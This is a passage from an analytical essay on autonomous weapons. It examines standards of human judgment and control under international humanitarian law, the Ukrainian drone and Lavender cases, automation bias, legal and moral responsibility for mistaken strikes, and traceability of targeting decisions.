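| The munitions choose their targets. An operator watches and can call them off. | Allowed, once senior officials have approved the weapon | Doubtful, because software identifies and selects | Probably allowed, as real-time supervision |
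| The munitions choose their targets for two hours with no link to anyone. | Allowed with the same approval, if the commander has assessed the area | Forbidden | Possibly allowed, because people set the area, time and target type |
| The brigade repeats these launches for two weeks on the original assessment, while villagers return. | The phrase sets no expiry date, but the launches would probably breach the duty of care and perhaps IHL | Forbidden | Probably too little involvement, though the ministry gives no threshold |

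The two-hour search without a communications link is the important case because jamming makes it the one armies most want to be able to carry out. An American commander could approve it, but a campaigner would say it is unlawful or should be.

In October 2022, a group of 70 states tried to combine the formulas in a statement, quoted by the ICRC, that referred to "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", taking one noun from each. The agreement did not last. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The wording matters because control suggests that someone can still affect the weapon after launch, whereas judgment can end at launch. "Good faith" alone would also lower the standard, since a commander can be sincere but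 badly informed, though adding "care" partly restores it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses different terms from the directive's. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, matches them to the directive's categories. A human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

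These labels show where a person acts in the sequence of an attack, but not what the person knew, how much time they had, or whether they could realistically refuse. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) divides human control into finer levels, based on research into how people supervise machines. A person may deliberate about a target before starting any attack, choose from a list that a program supplies, or approve a target that the program has already chosen. All three count as "in the loop", but the last makes it easy for the person to simply agree.

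A pilot's judgment about a strike can depend heavily on information the drone does not provide. The Kyiv Post describes a drone in use in Ukraine whose targeting software searches for truck-like objects and locks onto them, after which the pilot decides whether to order the strike. The occupation authorities had banned civilian traffic from the roads in question. A pilot who knows about the ban, and has checked that drivers obey it, has a reason to think a truck there is military. Without that knowledge, a pilot would still be "in the loop" but would have only an outline on a screen to judge by.

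Supervision requires enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link, according to a working paper on the site of UNODA (2019), the UN's disarmament office. The paper adds that supervision is not a panacea, because operators trust machines too much, lose track of the situation and feel morally distant from the result. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons as well as exercise appropriate judgment. Read strictly, this requirement would rule out the howitzer search without a communication link, which the existing formula allows.

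An attack may also involve human judgment even when the operator is "out of the loop". The crew of a Harpy, a drone that dives on radars, may launch it after a week of studying an air-defence site and confirming that no civilian radar operates nearby. That could involve far more thought about the target than clicking "approve".

### The ICRC's argument, and the reply from before launch

The ICRC bases its case on what IHL asks of people, and the argument runs as follows:

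1. States and armed groups can act only through human beings, so human beings must apply IHL. Some of its rules are addressed expressly to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. Those people must determine whether the attack is lawful. This requires judgment about particular circumstances, because a target's status, the likely civilian harm and the military advantage all change with time and place.
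3. Machines may perform technical tasks, but people must decide whether the object is a lawful target and whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to comply with the law.
4. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when it will happen.
5. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user must assess every possible strike beforehand, across the whole area and for the whole period in which the weapon is active.
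6. A person can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC therefore accepts that a commander can judge an attack before the weapon is activated. It compares activation to laying a mine, which already triggers several legal duties under a 1996 treaty protocol. But it wants attacks strictly limited to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in places with no civilians or civilian objects, with caps on the area, duration and number of strikes.

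Proportionality shows how demanding the fifth step is. If a force sends loitering munitions against several radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to weigh each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. If the munitions are instead searching for any target they can find, the commander has to justify each expected strike separately, without knowing which vehicle it will hit or who will be near it.

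The United States replies that commanders already make such assessments. As the Congressional Research Service describes the policy, a person who has studied the environment and decided to deploy the weapon has exercised the necessary judgment. According to the Lieber Institute article, American representatives also argue that IHL does not require the fixed standards other states propose, and that such standards could rule out legitimate capabilities. The reply has merit because the law requires a commander to act reasonably on the information available, and has never required anyone to watch a weapon hit its target.

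Arithmetic can help estimate how long a commander's assessment of an area stays true. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the howitzer area at random and independently, on average once every two hours. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/2), which is about 78% after 30 minutes, 37% after two hours and 5% after six. A commander who was right that the area was empty at launch would therefore probably be wrong by the end of the munitions' two-hour flight. Doubling the area would roughly double the arrivals and so have the same effect as doubling the time. A vehicle that entered would not necessarily be hit, since the weapon would still have to mistake it for a howitzer or strike a howitzer beside it.

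The two sides can agree on all of that and still draw different conclusions. The ICRC holds that a commander who cannot foresee the later strikes may not authorise them, so the area and time of operation must be reduced enough for the commander's assessment to remain valid. In the American view, the growing risk is one factor in the commander's overall decision, and there is no fixed maximum. The two sides also read the duty of precaution differently. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. When the link is jammed, cancelling is not feasible, and a defender of the weapon could argue that the law requires nothing more. The ICRC replies that the choice of weapon is itself a precaution. If another available weapon would let someone intervene and spare civilians, the commander may have to use it.

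The ICRC has the stronger argument about coverage, because an assessment that covers only the first half hour is not a judgment about a strike in the second hour. Its specific limits are less clearly part of present law, and it partly concedes this by asking for a new treaty and noting that states disagree about what existing rules require.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human choosing the targets. According to the military news site SOFX, he spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. He was describing a single test some two years earlier. A Ukrainian report, Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, gives the details. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres toward the front near Bakhmut and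 Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes. They then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to destroy whatever their recognition software found in a chosen area. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck.

Kokhanovskyy certainly made the claim, and Ukraine's official policy does forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Almost everything else depends on his word. There is no recording of the attack. The later flights could have shown bodies and a wreck, but they could hardly have shown what killed the men, because artillery and piloted drones were also in use on that front.

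Accounts differ on how many people were killed. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives two, Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) gives "at least two", and Главком reports several. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, but other reports place it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and Ukraine's large counter-offensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. The number of articles adds little support for the claim because they all trace back to the same man. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. An officer told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control, but he had no part in the test, so his statement doesn't contradict the claim.

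Kokhanovskyy's claim seems plausible but unproven. He may have an interest in the story, since he said that officials were discussing with defence firms whether to relax the ban. But his present company had no connection with the test, according to РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, and he seems unlikely to have invented, at his own government's embassy, something that government prohibits.

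If the account is true, people chose the area, the moment and the number of drones. An American lawyer could call that judgment if whoever approved the launch had good grounds to believe that only enemy fighters were there. A British official might regard the chosen area as a parameter, though perhaps not a sufficient one. Control as the campaigners define it was absent once the drones began to search, and the ICRC would object to any use against people. Kokhanovskyy's own summary, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes, is damaging by all of these standards: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". It makes no exception for a soldier who was wounded or had put up his hands.

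Nobody has published the facts needed to go further, including who approved the launch, what that person knew about the area, what the software treated as a target and how long it searched. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues more generally that human control becomes an illusion when drones are jammed in flight and nobody can verify what they detected. That goes slightly too far, because a lack of evidence afterwards does not prove that nobody exercised judgment beforehand, but it does mean that outsiders must rely on the commander's word that someone did.

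### Twenty seconds for a name

People were in the loop throughout Israel's use of Lavender, a decision-support system. *"Lavender"* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and spoke anonymously. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Before approving the bombing of a suspected junior militant, they said, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on the name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them right, and then approved the system for wide use.

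On those figures, one officer could work through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it would have had no real connection to a militant group. Checking the target's sex could catch a mistake only when the person was a woman, so a civilian man with a militant's name or old telephone would pass.

The Israeli military rejected this description in a reply to the Guardian, which had also published the testimony. The military said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that the tool was a list of operatives whom forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in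 international law and in the military's own additional restrictions.

The two accounts contradict each other on what the software does. They conflict less on the checks, because a directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The testimony is anonymous, and readers cannot tell how typical those officers' experience was. But six insiders described what happened in practice, whereas the military answered mainly with its rules and gave no figure for the time analysts spent. Records of each approval would show how officers carried out the checks, but neither side has published any.

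If the officers are right, labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are badly misleading. A commander who thinks for an hour before releasing an autonomous weapon over an empty stretch of sea would have exercised more judgment than a person who approves each target by name.

### How readily people defer to a machine

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. Some of the clearest recent evidence for it comes from medicine, where experimenters know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That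 group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

Earlier experiments found larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans alongside suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Both medical studies compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap reflects the benefit of good advice.

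*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports the experiments closest to targeting. Holbrook and colleagues tested 558 people in two simulations of drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images, decided whether one showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, including about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment.

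However, people do not always defer. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. Training may therefore help, though the Pakistani doctors had been trained and still followed planted errors.

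None of these studies tested officers choosing real targets, so a staff could not use the percentages directly in a risk estimate. But the studies do cast doubt on the popular safeguard of having an officer record an opinion before seeing the machine's output. Holbrook's participants formed an opinion first and then abandoned it, but they had nothing else to consult. An officer who has a second source, such as live video or a separate intelligence report, has some basis for continuing to disagree with the software.

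### Making judgment checkable

A superior or an investigator could check whether someone exercised judgment only if the rules of engagement specified who judges, when, with what information and how much time.

Drafters can specify who must approve the use of force through the San Remo Handbook's "retained" rules, which reserve approval to a stated level of command. For an autonomous weapon, that approval should cover a particular launch, because an investigator could not learn anything about the assessment behind one strike from a general permission to use the weapon in a theatre. For a system like Lavender, the rule would have to distinguish the analyst who confirms the target's identity from the commander who approves the attack, because each may otherwise assume that the other has checked.

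The person must finish the assessment before activation or, where a link exists, before each strike. The assessment must also be recent, and approval must lapse when the assessment is no longer reliable. In the howitzer example, a commander who wanted at least a 75% chance that no civilian vehicle had entered would have to end the search after about 35 minutes or arrange for someone to look again. The required percentage is a policy choice, and ROE are a suitable place to set it.

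The information requirement should specify which facts the person must have and how recent those facts must be. For the howitzers, these would include the state of the villages, the likely civilian traffic and the weapon's error rate in similar terrain. For a named individual, they would include information from at least one source that the software did not use in making its recommendation. An instruction to "review the target" is too vague, because an officer who checks only that the target is male can claim to have followed it.

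A minimum time per target is the easiest of the four to record and the easiest to evade, since an officer can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. It also cannot apply to a gun that defends a ship against missiles, because the captain must make the judgment before switching the gun to automatic. For deliberate attacks, a cap on approvals per officer per shift would probably work better, because it removes the incentive to hurry.

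A force can also check whether its reviewers ever reject a recommendation. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, as the officers said of Lavender, and the errors occur at random. The chance that 50 consecutive recommendations contain no error is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so an officer who has approved 50 in a row has almost certainly approved a mistake. A commander who sees that record has good reason to suspend the officer's authority until someone has reviewed the files.

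## Who answers for an unlawful or mistaken attack

Five kinds of responsibility may apply after an unlawful or mistaken attack. Each has its own test, and autonomy complicates a different part of each. For example, a commander needs fairly little evidence to suspend an officer for approving targets too readily, which is a disciplinary measure, but convicting the same officer of a war crime requires much more.

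| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | What an accuser must show | Where autonomy makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Anyone who contributed to the harm | The person could foresee and influence the result, and acted badly | The person may have had little influence over which target the weapon chose |
| Individual criminal | Whoever committed, ordered or assisted a war crime | An unlawful act and a guilty state of mind | The person who launched the weapon may not have known what it would hit |
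| Command | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | A weapon cannot commit a crime, so there may be nothing to prevent or punish |
| Disciplinary | A member of the armed forces | The person had a duty or an order and failed to carry it out | Existing orders may impose no definite duty concerning the weapon |
| State | The state whose forces attacked | The forces' conduct breached an international obligation | A mistaken strike may be an accident and not a breach |

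One strike can involve several of these or none. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) separates causation, the chain of events behind a death, from attribution, the judgment about who should bear legal responsibility for it. A programmer, an operator and a commander may all help cause a death without any of them committing a crime.

### What a prosecutor must prove

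Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), the court may convict a person of a war crime only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different test. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The ICC's judges have read the second possibility as requiring near certainty. An operator who releases a munition knowing only that it has a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a civilian vehicle would not satisfy Article 30.

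Other courts have required less than the ICC. For some war crimes, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only recklessness, meaning that the accused knew of a risk and accepted it. Ordinary negligence was not enough. A commander who knows that a classifier often mistakes farm trucks for army trucks and releases the weapon over a busy road anyway could be convicted under the tribunal's approach, but would have an arguable defence at the ICC. The United States has not joined the Rome Statute and normally tries its own troops under its own military law.

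West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, points out that someone who uses a weapon to deliberately kill civilians is no less liable because the weapon contains AI. Cases in which nobody meant any harm are more difficult. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, expects that in many of them no human will have had the intent that criminal law requires. Recklessness is also hard to prove if the weapon did something its users had no particular reason to expect.

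Article 28 of the Rome Statute extends liability to commanders who took no part in a crime. The prosecutor must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed the crime, and that it resulted from a failure to control them properly. The commander must also have known, or in the circumstances should have known, about the crime, and have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or bring those responsible to justice. Customary law, in the ICRC's formulation, requires that the commander "knew, or had reason to know". The Yugoslavia tribunal took this to mean having information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. "Should have known" is probably stricter on commanders, since they can fail that test by not seeking information.

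Autonomy could in one respect make a commander's knowledge easier to prove. Munitions that run the same software share its faults, whereas one soldier's misconduct is weak evidence about what the next soldier will do. If one munition attacks an ambulance because of its target profile, every commander who receives the report has reason to suspect that the others could do the same.

The larger obstacle is that command responsibility depends on somebody else's crime. It applies normally if an operator deliberately misuses a weapon and the commander ignores it. If the weapon makes an error and no subordinate has committed a crime, the commander has no crime to answer for. Dickinson describes the legal scholar Jens Ohlin's attempt to get around this. Ohlin compares an autonomous weapon to a bureaucracy, a "machine" of officials through which leaders commit crimes, and argues that the commander's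 control matters more than the subordinate's state of mind. Dickinson doubts that "effective control" transfers so easily to complex weapons, and notes that even Ohlin would require recklessness.

West thinks critics exaggerate the problem. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the weapon, authorised a use consistent with its purpose and with IHL, and met the duties of command if something went wrong. On her account, a commander who fails any of these tests is liable if a war crime follows. This is too broad, because a commander may fail to understand a weapon through mere carelessness, and carelessness does not turn a mistaken strike into a war crime. But she is right to compare autonomous weapons with ordinary ones, which also kill civilians without anyone committing a crime. The question is whether autonomy makes such deaths more common or harder to trace to somebody's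 fault.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the problem is moral as well as legal. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but they do not justify the killing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

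1. A force may fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible either, once the machine really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence its choices but do not determine them.
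4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer.
5. Nobody else is a suitable candidate.
6. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He adds that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. He accepts that individual accidents may leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result.

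Sparrow uses child soldiers as an analogy for his second and third premises. Children are independent enough that the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, but not mature enough to bear full responsibility themselves. He expects advanced weapons to be in the same position. Commanders could agree to take the blame anyway, but he thinks it would be unfair to punish them for what they could not control.

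The argument is weaker against present weapons than people who cite it sometimes suggest. Sparrow himself compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, whose crews accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A Harpy that dives on a radar has no reasons of its own. The third premise requires a kind of autonomy that goes beyond unpredictability, and Sparrow concedes that its precise nature "must remain somewhat mysterious". But he also raises a version of the problem that already exists. A pilot who relies on an AI system's identification of a target makes the final decision to attack, but may have no way to check that identification.

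The concern has also persisted as the technology has changed since 2007. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn of an accountability gap when AI takes part in value judgements, particularly if systems behave in ways nobody programmed.

### Risk, shared blame and war torts

One reply to Sparrow is that a commander can answer for taking a risk even if he did not control the result. We blame a quarry owner who sets off explosives beside an open road, even though he does not control where the stones land. IHL supports this reply. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, found wide agreement among states and experts that users need some knowledge of how a weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings. Launching a weapon so unpredictable that its user cannot judge whether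 the attack will be lawful is already a serious fault, so the unpredictability counts against the commander rather than excusing him.

This seems a good answer to premise 3, but it covers only unreasonable risks. If the commander investigated properly, accepted a small risk and was unlucky, he can explain his decision to the relatives but does not deserve punishment. For such cases, Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts in advance for whatever the machine does. Consent makes that arrangement fairer to the person who takes the blame, but it does not make him guilty, and a criminal court could not convict him just because he had volunteered.

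Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes it, so each person can answer for their own contribution. Sparrow considers the programmer and the commander separately and rejects each as solely responsible, which leaves open whether they are responsible together. In practice, though, the shares can become very small. If ten people each did something slightly wrong, none may have done enough to justify a serious penalty.

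A state could be held liable for an unlawful or mistaken attack even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Crootof (2015), in *War Torts*, proposes that international law develop a counterpart to domestic tort law, under which people pay for harm they cause without necessarily being criminals. The journal's summary mentions the sinking of a cruise ship and the downing of a passenger jet as acts that an autonomous weapon might commit without anyone behaving intentionally or recklessly. Under Crootof's proposal, the state would pay for such harm. She prefers this to extending criminal law to cover negligence, which she fears would damage the law it was meant to help. Careless deaths are common in war, and a court that treated all of them as war crimes could prosecute almost any commander.

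Dickinson doubts that the proposal adds much to existing law. States are already responsible for their forces' violations of IHL, including those that are not crimes. West notes that this holds even if soldiers exceed their instructions, and that the state must then stop the wrongful conduct and make reparations. The bigger difficulty is finding a court. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between consenting states, and governments are often reluctant to bring them. Domestic courts may grant immunity to the government and its contractors.

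State liability can bring compensation to victims' families, but the Iran Air case shows its limits. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the *Vincennes* destroyed Flight 655. In 1996 the two governments settled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The families could not sue in that court themselves, so they depended on a government willing to pursue the case, and the settlement came nearly eight years after the attack.

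The existing law of state responsibility also does not cover lawful harm. An attacker who does everything feasible to verify a target and still makes a reasonable mistake has arguably not breached IHL. Crootof (2022) proposes in *War Torts* to extend liability to lawful acts that harm civilians, whether or not autonomous weapons are involved. This would add to existing law, and it answers Dickinson's first objection better than the original proposal did.

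Compensation cannot do everything that punishment does. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that holding individuals to account deters future offenders and assures victims that someone has condemned the wrong done to them. A payment from a defence ministry's budget may do little to achieve either. Rules of engagement could partly fill this gap, because a force can punish someone for breaching them without proving a war crime.

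### Punishment without a war crime

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Humans chose the target. According to Dickinson, the aircraft had left early without the no-strike list, its video link had failed, and officers who had both the list and the target's coordinates did not notice that the coordinates were on the list. The ground commander justified the strike as self-defence. Investigators called it "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist", according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*.

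U.S. Central Command reported that certain personnel had failed to comply with both the ROE and the law of armed conflict. It said these failures were not a war crime because that term was typically reserved for intentional acts. Courthouse News reported that John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed requirement of intent "flatly wrong". His objection had merit because some tribunals accept recklessness, but the investigators also found that nobody involved knew they were firing on a hospital.

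Sixteen service members, including a general, received penalties ranging from removal from command to retraining, which were light for 42 deaths. But the case shows that a military can identify a breach of ROE and punish individuals for it while denying that anyone committed a war crime. Dickinson calls such measures administrative accountability and says they can correct an organisation as well as an individual. After Kunduz, the Secretary of Defense ordered a review of ROE and training, and after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an expert task force recommended ways to reduce the risks.

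A force can also go further and bring charges. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American armed forces' criminal code, contains three relevant offences:

- Violating a lawful general order or regulation. The prosecutor need not prove that the accused knew of it.
- Failing to obey any other lawful order, if the accused knew of the order and had a duty to obey it.
- Dereliction of duty, which can be wilful or negligent, if the accused knew or reasonably should have known of the duty.

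None of the three offences requires proof that the accused intended to harm a civilian, or that anyone committed a war crime. But the wording of the order matters a great deal. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which explains how to apply the code, says that general orders which only supply guidelines or advice may not be enforceable under the first offence. "Exercise appropriate judgment when using autonomous munitions" looks much like a guideline, whereas "Do not activate the munition after 06:00" is an order that an operator either obeys or breaks.

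British law reaches a similar result through different provisions. Under section 12 of the Armed Forces Act 2006, disobeying a lawful command is an offence only if the person intended to disobey or was reckless about it, so an operator who forgot a time limit would probably not be guilty. Section 13, on standing orders, covers people who could reasonably be expected to know of the order, though lawyers might dispute whether a particular ROE message counts as a standing order. Section 15 makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently, and probably fits the forgetful operator best. In both countries, a clear clause on activation creates a duty that a named person can breach. Prosecutors can also bring ordinary homicide charges for very serious negligence.

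### One truck and four roles

In a hypothetical case, a brigade sends a loitering munition to attack enemy supply trucks on a country road. The munition flies for an hour, and its approved target profile has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

At 02:00 an army software team changes the profile so that the munition can recognise trucks under tarpaulins. The team's tests show that the false-alarm rate has risen to 2%, but nobody tells the brigade. At 05:00 the commander reads a traffic survey and authorises an attack "this morning". The survey predicts about five civilian trucks an hour before 07:00 and about 50 an hour afterwards, when farmers drive to market. A fault delays the launcher, and the operator activates the munition at 07:30. It destroys a truck carrying vegetables and kills the driver.

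If the classifier's errors are independent and the munition doesn't go after a real target first, the chance that it flags at least one civilian truck is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate and *n* is the number of civilian trucks.

| Time of flight | Old profile (0.1%) | New profile (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 07:00, with 5 civilian trucks | 0.5% | 10% |
| After 07:00, with 50 civilian trucks | 5% | 64% |

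The software change alone would have raised the risk of an attack on a civilian truck to about 10%, and the delay alone to about 5%. Together they raised it above 50%. The software team can blame the delay and the brigade the software, and both would be partly right.

On these facts, nobody committed a war crime under Article 30, because nobody meant to hit a civilian truck or knew that the munition would. Command responsibility doesn't apply either, because no subordinate committed a crime. Even a commander who knew both facts and accepted a 64% risk would have been reckless rather than nearly certain of the result, so the verdict could depend on which court heard the case.

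Discipline for an unlawful or mistaken attack depends on how specific the rules of engagement are. A vague rule might read: "Commanders may use autonomous munitions against supply vehicles with appropriate judgment and care." A specific version would require the commander to set a latest activation time, based on a traffic estimate that covers the whole flight. It would forbid the operator to activate the munition without such a time, after that time has passed, or with a profile other than the one named in the approval. It would also forbid the head of the software team to release a changed profile until a named officer has accepted the test results and informed the units that use the profile.

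| Who | Under the vague rule | Under the specific rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Probably escapes punishment, having read a survey and considered the risk | In breach, for setting no latest activation time |
| Operator | No breach, because 07:30 is still "this morning" | In breach, for activating without a time limit, and for using the wrong profile if the launcher displayed the version |
| Head of the software team, if a soldier | No clear duty to tell the brigade, though a charge of negligent dereliction is possible | In breach, for releasing the profile without acceptance |
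| State | Responsible if its forces failed to take feasible precautions | Responsible on the same test, but the failure is easier to prove |

The state's own rule changes its position because the rule is evidence of what was feasible. A government that ordered commanders to use current traffic estimates could hardly tell a court that obtaining one was impractical. To establish any of these breaches, an investigator would also need surviving records of the approval, the activation and the profile version.

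Suppose that everyone had obeyed the specific rule. The munition would have flown before 07:00 with the old profile, and the risk of a false flag would have been about 0.5% per flight. Over 200 such flights, the chance of at least one would still be about 63%. If one of those flights killed the truck's driver, no one would have breached an order, and the state might have complied with IHL. The family would probably receive only a voluntary payment, if anything, unless states adopted something like Crootof's later proposal.

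Discipline doesn't fully answer Sparrow either. The operator in the example would face punishment for a late activation, which the driver's relatives may reasonably feel is a small offence compared with a death. But they would know who had done what, which is part of what Sparrow says they are owed.

### People the rules do not reach

Rules of engagement bind the members of a force, but companies supply much of the software for autonomous weapons. If a vendor's engineer had changed the profile from an office at home, the engineer would not have breached a military order. American military law covers some contractors who accompany troops in the field, and British law covers some civilians with the forces, but neither would normally cover that engineer. A force can require vendors by contract to report changes and test results, and the remedy for a breach is then financial.

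Suing the vendor may not work. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), American courts have protected military contractors from many design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. A vendor that hid the 2% false-alarm rate could lose this protection. Geoffrey Corn has proposed making the officials who procure such weapons answer for foreseeable failures in how the weapons are reviewed and tested, which would at least place a duty on someone inside the government.

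Coalitions create a similar problem. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published an article about commanders who must act within 90 seconds on target recommendations from a partner's AI system that the commanders neither built nor reviewed. Australian ROE bind the commander but not the partner's software team. The article, like Vestner, calls for a rule on when an updated model needs a new legal review. Without such a rule, an Australian officer might not learn that the system had changed.

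Specific rules can also shift blame to junior personnel. The operator's breach in the example is the easiest to prove, because an activation has an exact time, whereas the commander can argue about what the traffic estimate covered. The operator is also the most junior of the three and had the least influence over the risk. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. This may not always happen, since a general was among the 16 people punished over the Kunduz attack.

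Drafters can reduce the danger by giving each duty to the person who has the information and authority to carry it out. An operator should not have to certify a profile if the launcher does not display the profile's version, and should be able to refuse an approval that lacks a time limit without risking a charge of disobedience. Even then, as Dickinson acknowledges, enforcement depends on the military's willingness to investigate itself. The officers who decide whether to bring charges may also have written the rules or pressed for the attack.

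## Traceability of targeting decisions

An investigator cannot prove that an operator activated a munition too late, or that a software team released an untested target profile, without records from before and during the attack. People use "traceability" to mean three different things, and a force can have any one of them without the other two. The Pentagon's traceability principle therefore may not create a duty to keep these records, although it seems like the natural source of one.

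### Documentation, records and explanations

Build documentation covers a system's training data, design choices, tests and changes between versions. An engagement record covers what happened in one attack. An explanation gives the reasons the system treated a particular object as a target.

Suppose a loitering munition destroys a tractor. An investigator might learn from the build documentation that the training images included hardly any tractors. She could learn from the engagement record that at 14:07 the munition classified an object beside a barn as a howitzer and dived on it. An explanation would identify what in the image led to that classification, perhaps a raised loader arm that resembled a gun barrel.

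A simple naval mine with a magnetic trigger keeps no log, but it is easy to explain because it goes off when a large enough steel hull passes. A drone that recognises targets with a neural network may store every frame of its video, yet its makers may not know why one frame scored higher than the next. The records are also usually split between the manufacturer or procurement office, which has the build documentation, and the unit, which has the engagement record. Analysts have to work out an explanation after the event.

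### What the Pentagon and NATO principles require

The Department of Defense's traceability principle, like the Defense Innovation Board's draft, calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documentation, all of which can exist before a weapon's first attack.

The principle arguably also requires records of how a system is used. The adopted text covers the department's deployment of AI as well as its development, and personnel must understand the system's "operational methods". A commander who cannot find out what a weapon did has a poor understanding of how it operates. Auditors would also struggle to check a method without any data from its use.

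The narrower reading is more convincing because the principle requires only a general understanding of how a system works. A force could therefore comply if it had complete design files and well-trained operators, even without a record of any attack. The principle gives drafters a good reason to require engagement records, but the requirement itself has to come from another order.

In October 2021 allied defence ministers adopted a NATO AI strategy whose equivalent principle has a more ambitious title, "explainability and traceability". The principle calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. The principle itself also includes verification, assessment and validation by NATO or its members. But it does not specify who must understand the system, whereas the Pentagon's principle specifies "relevant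 personnel". It also requires only that people can understand applications in general, without requiring an explanation for each output. Neither principle expressly requires a force to keep data from an attack.

### The software instruction of September 2026

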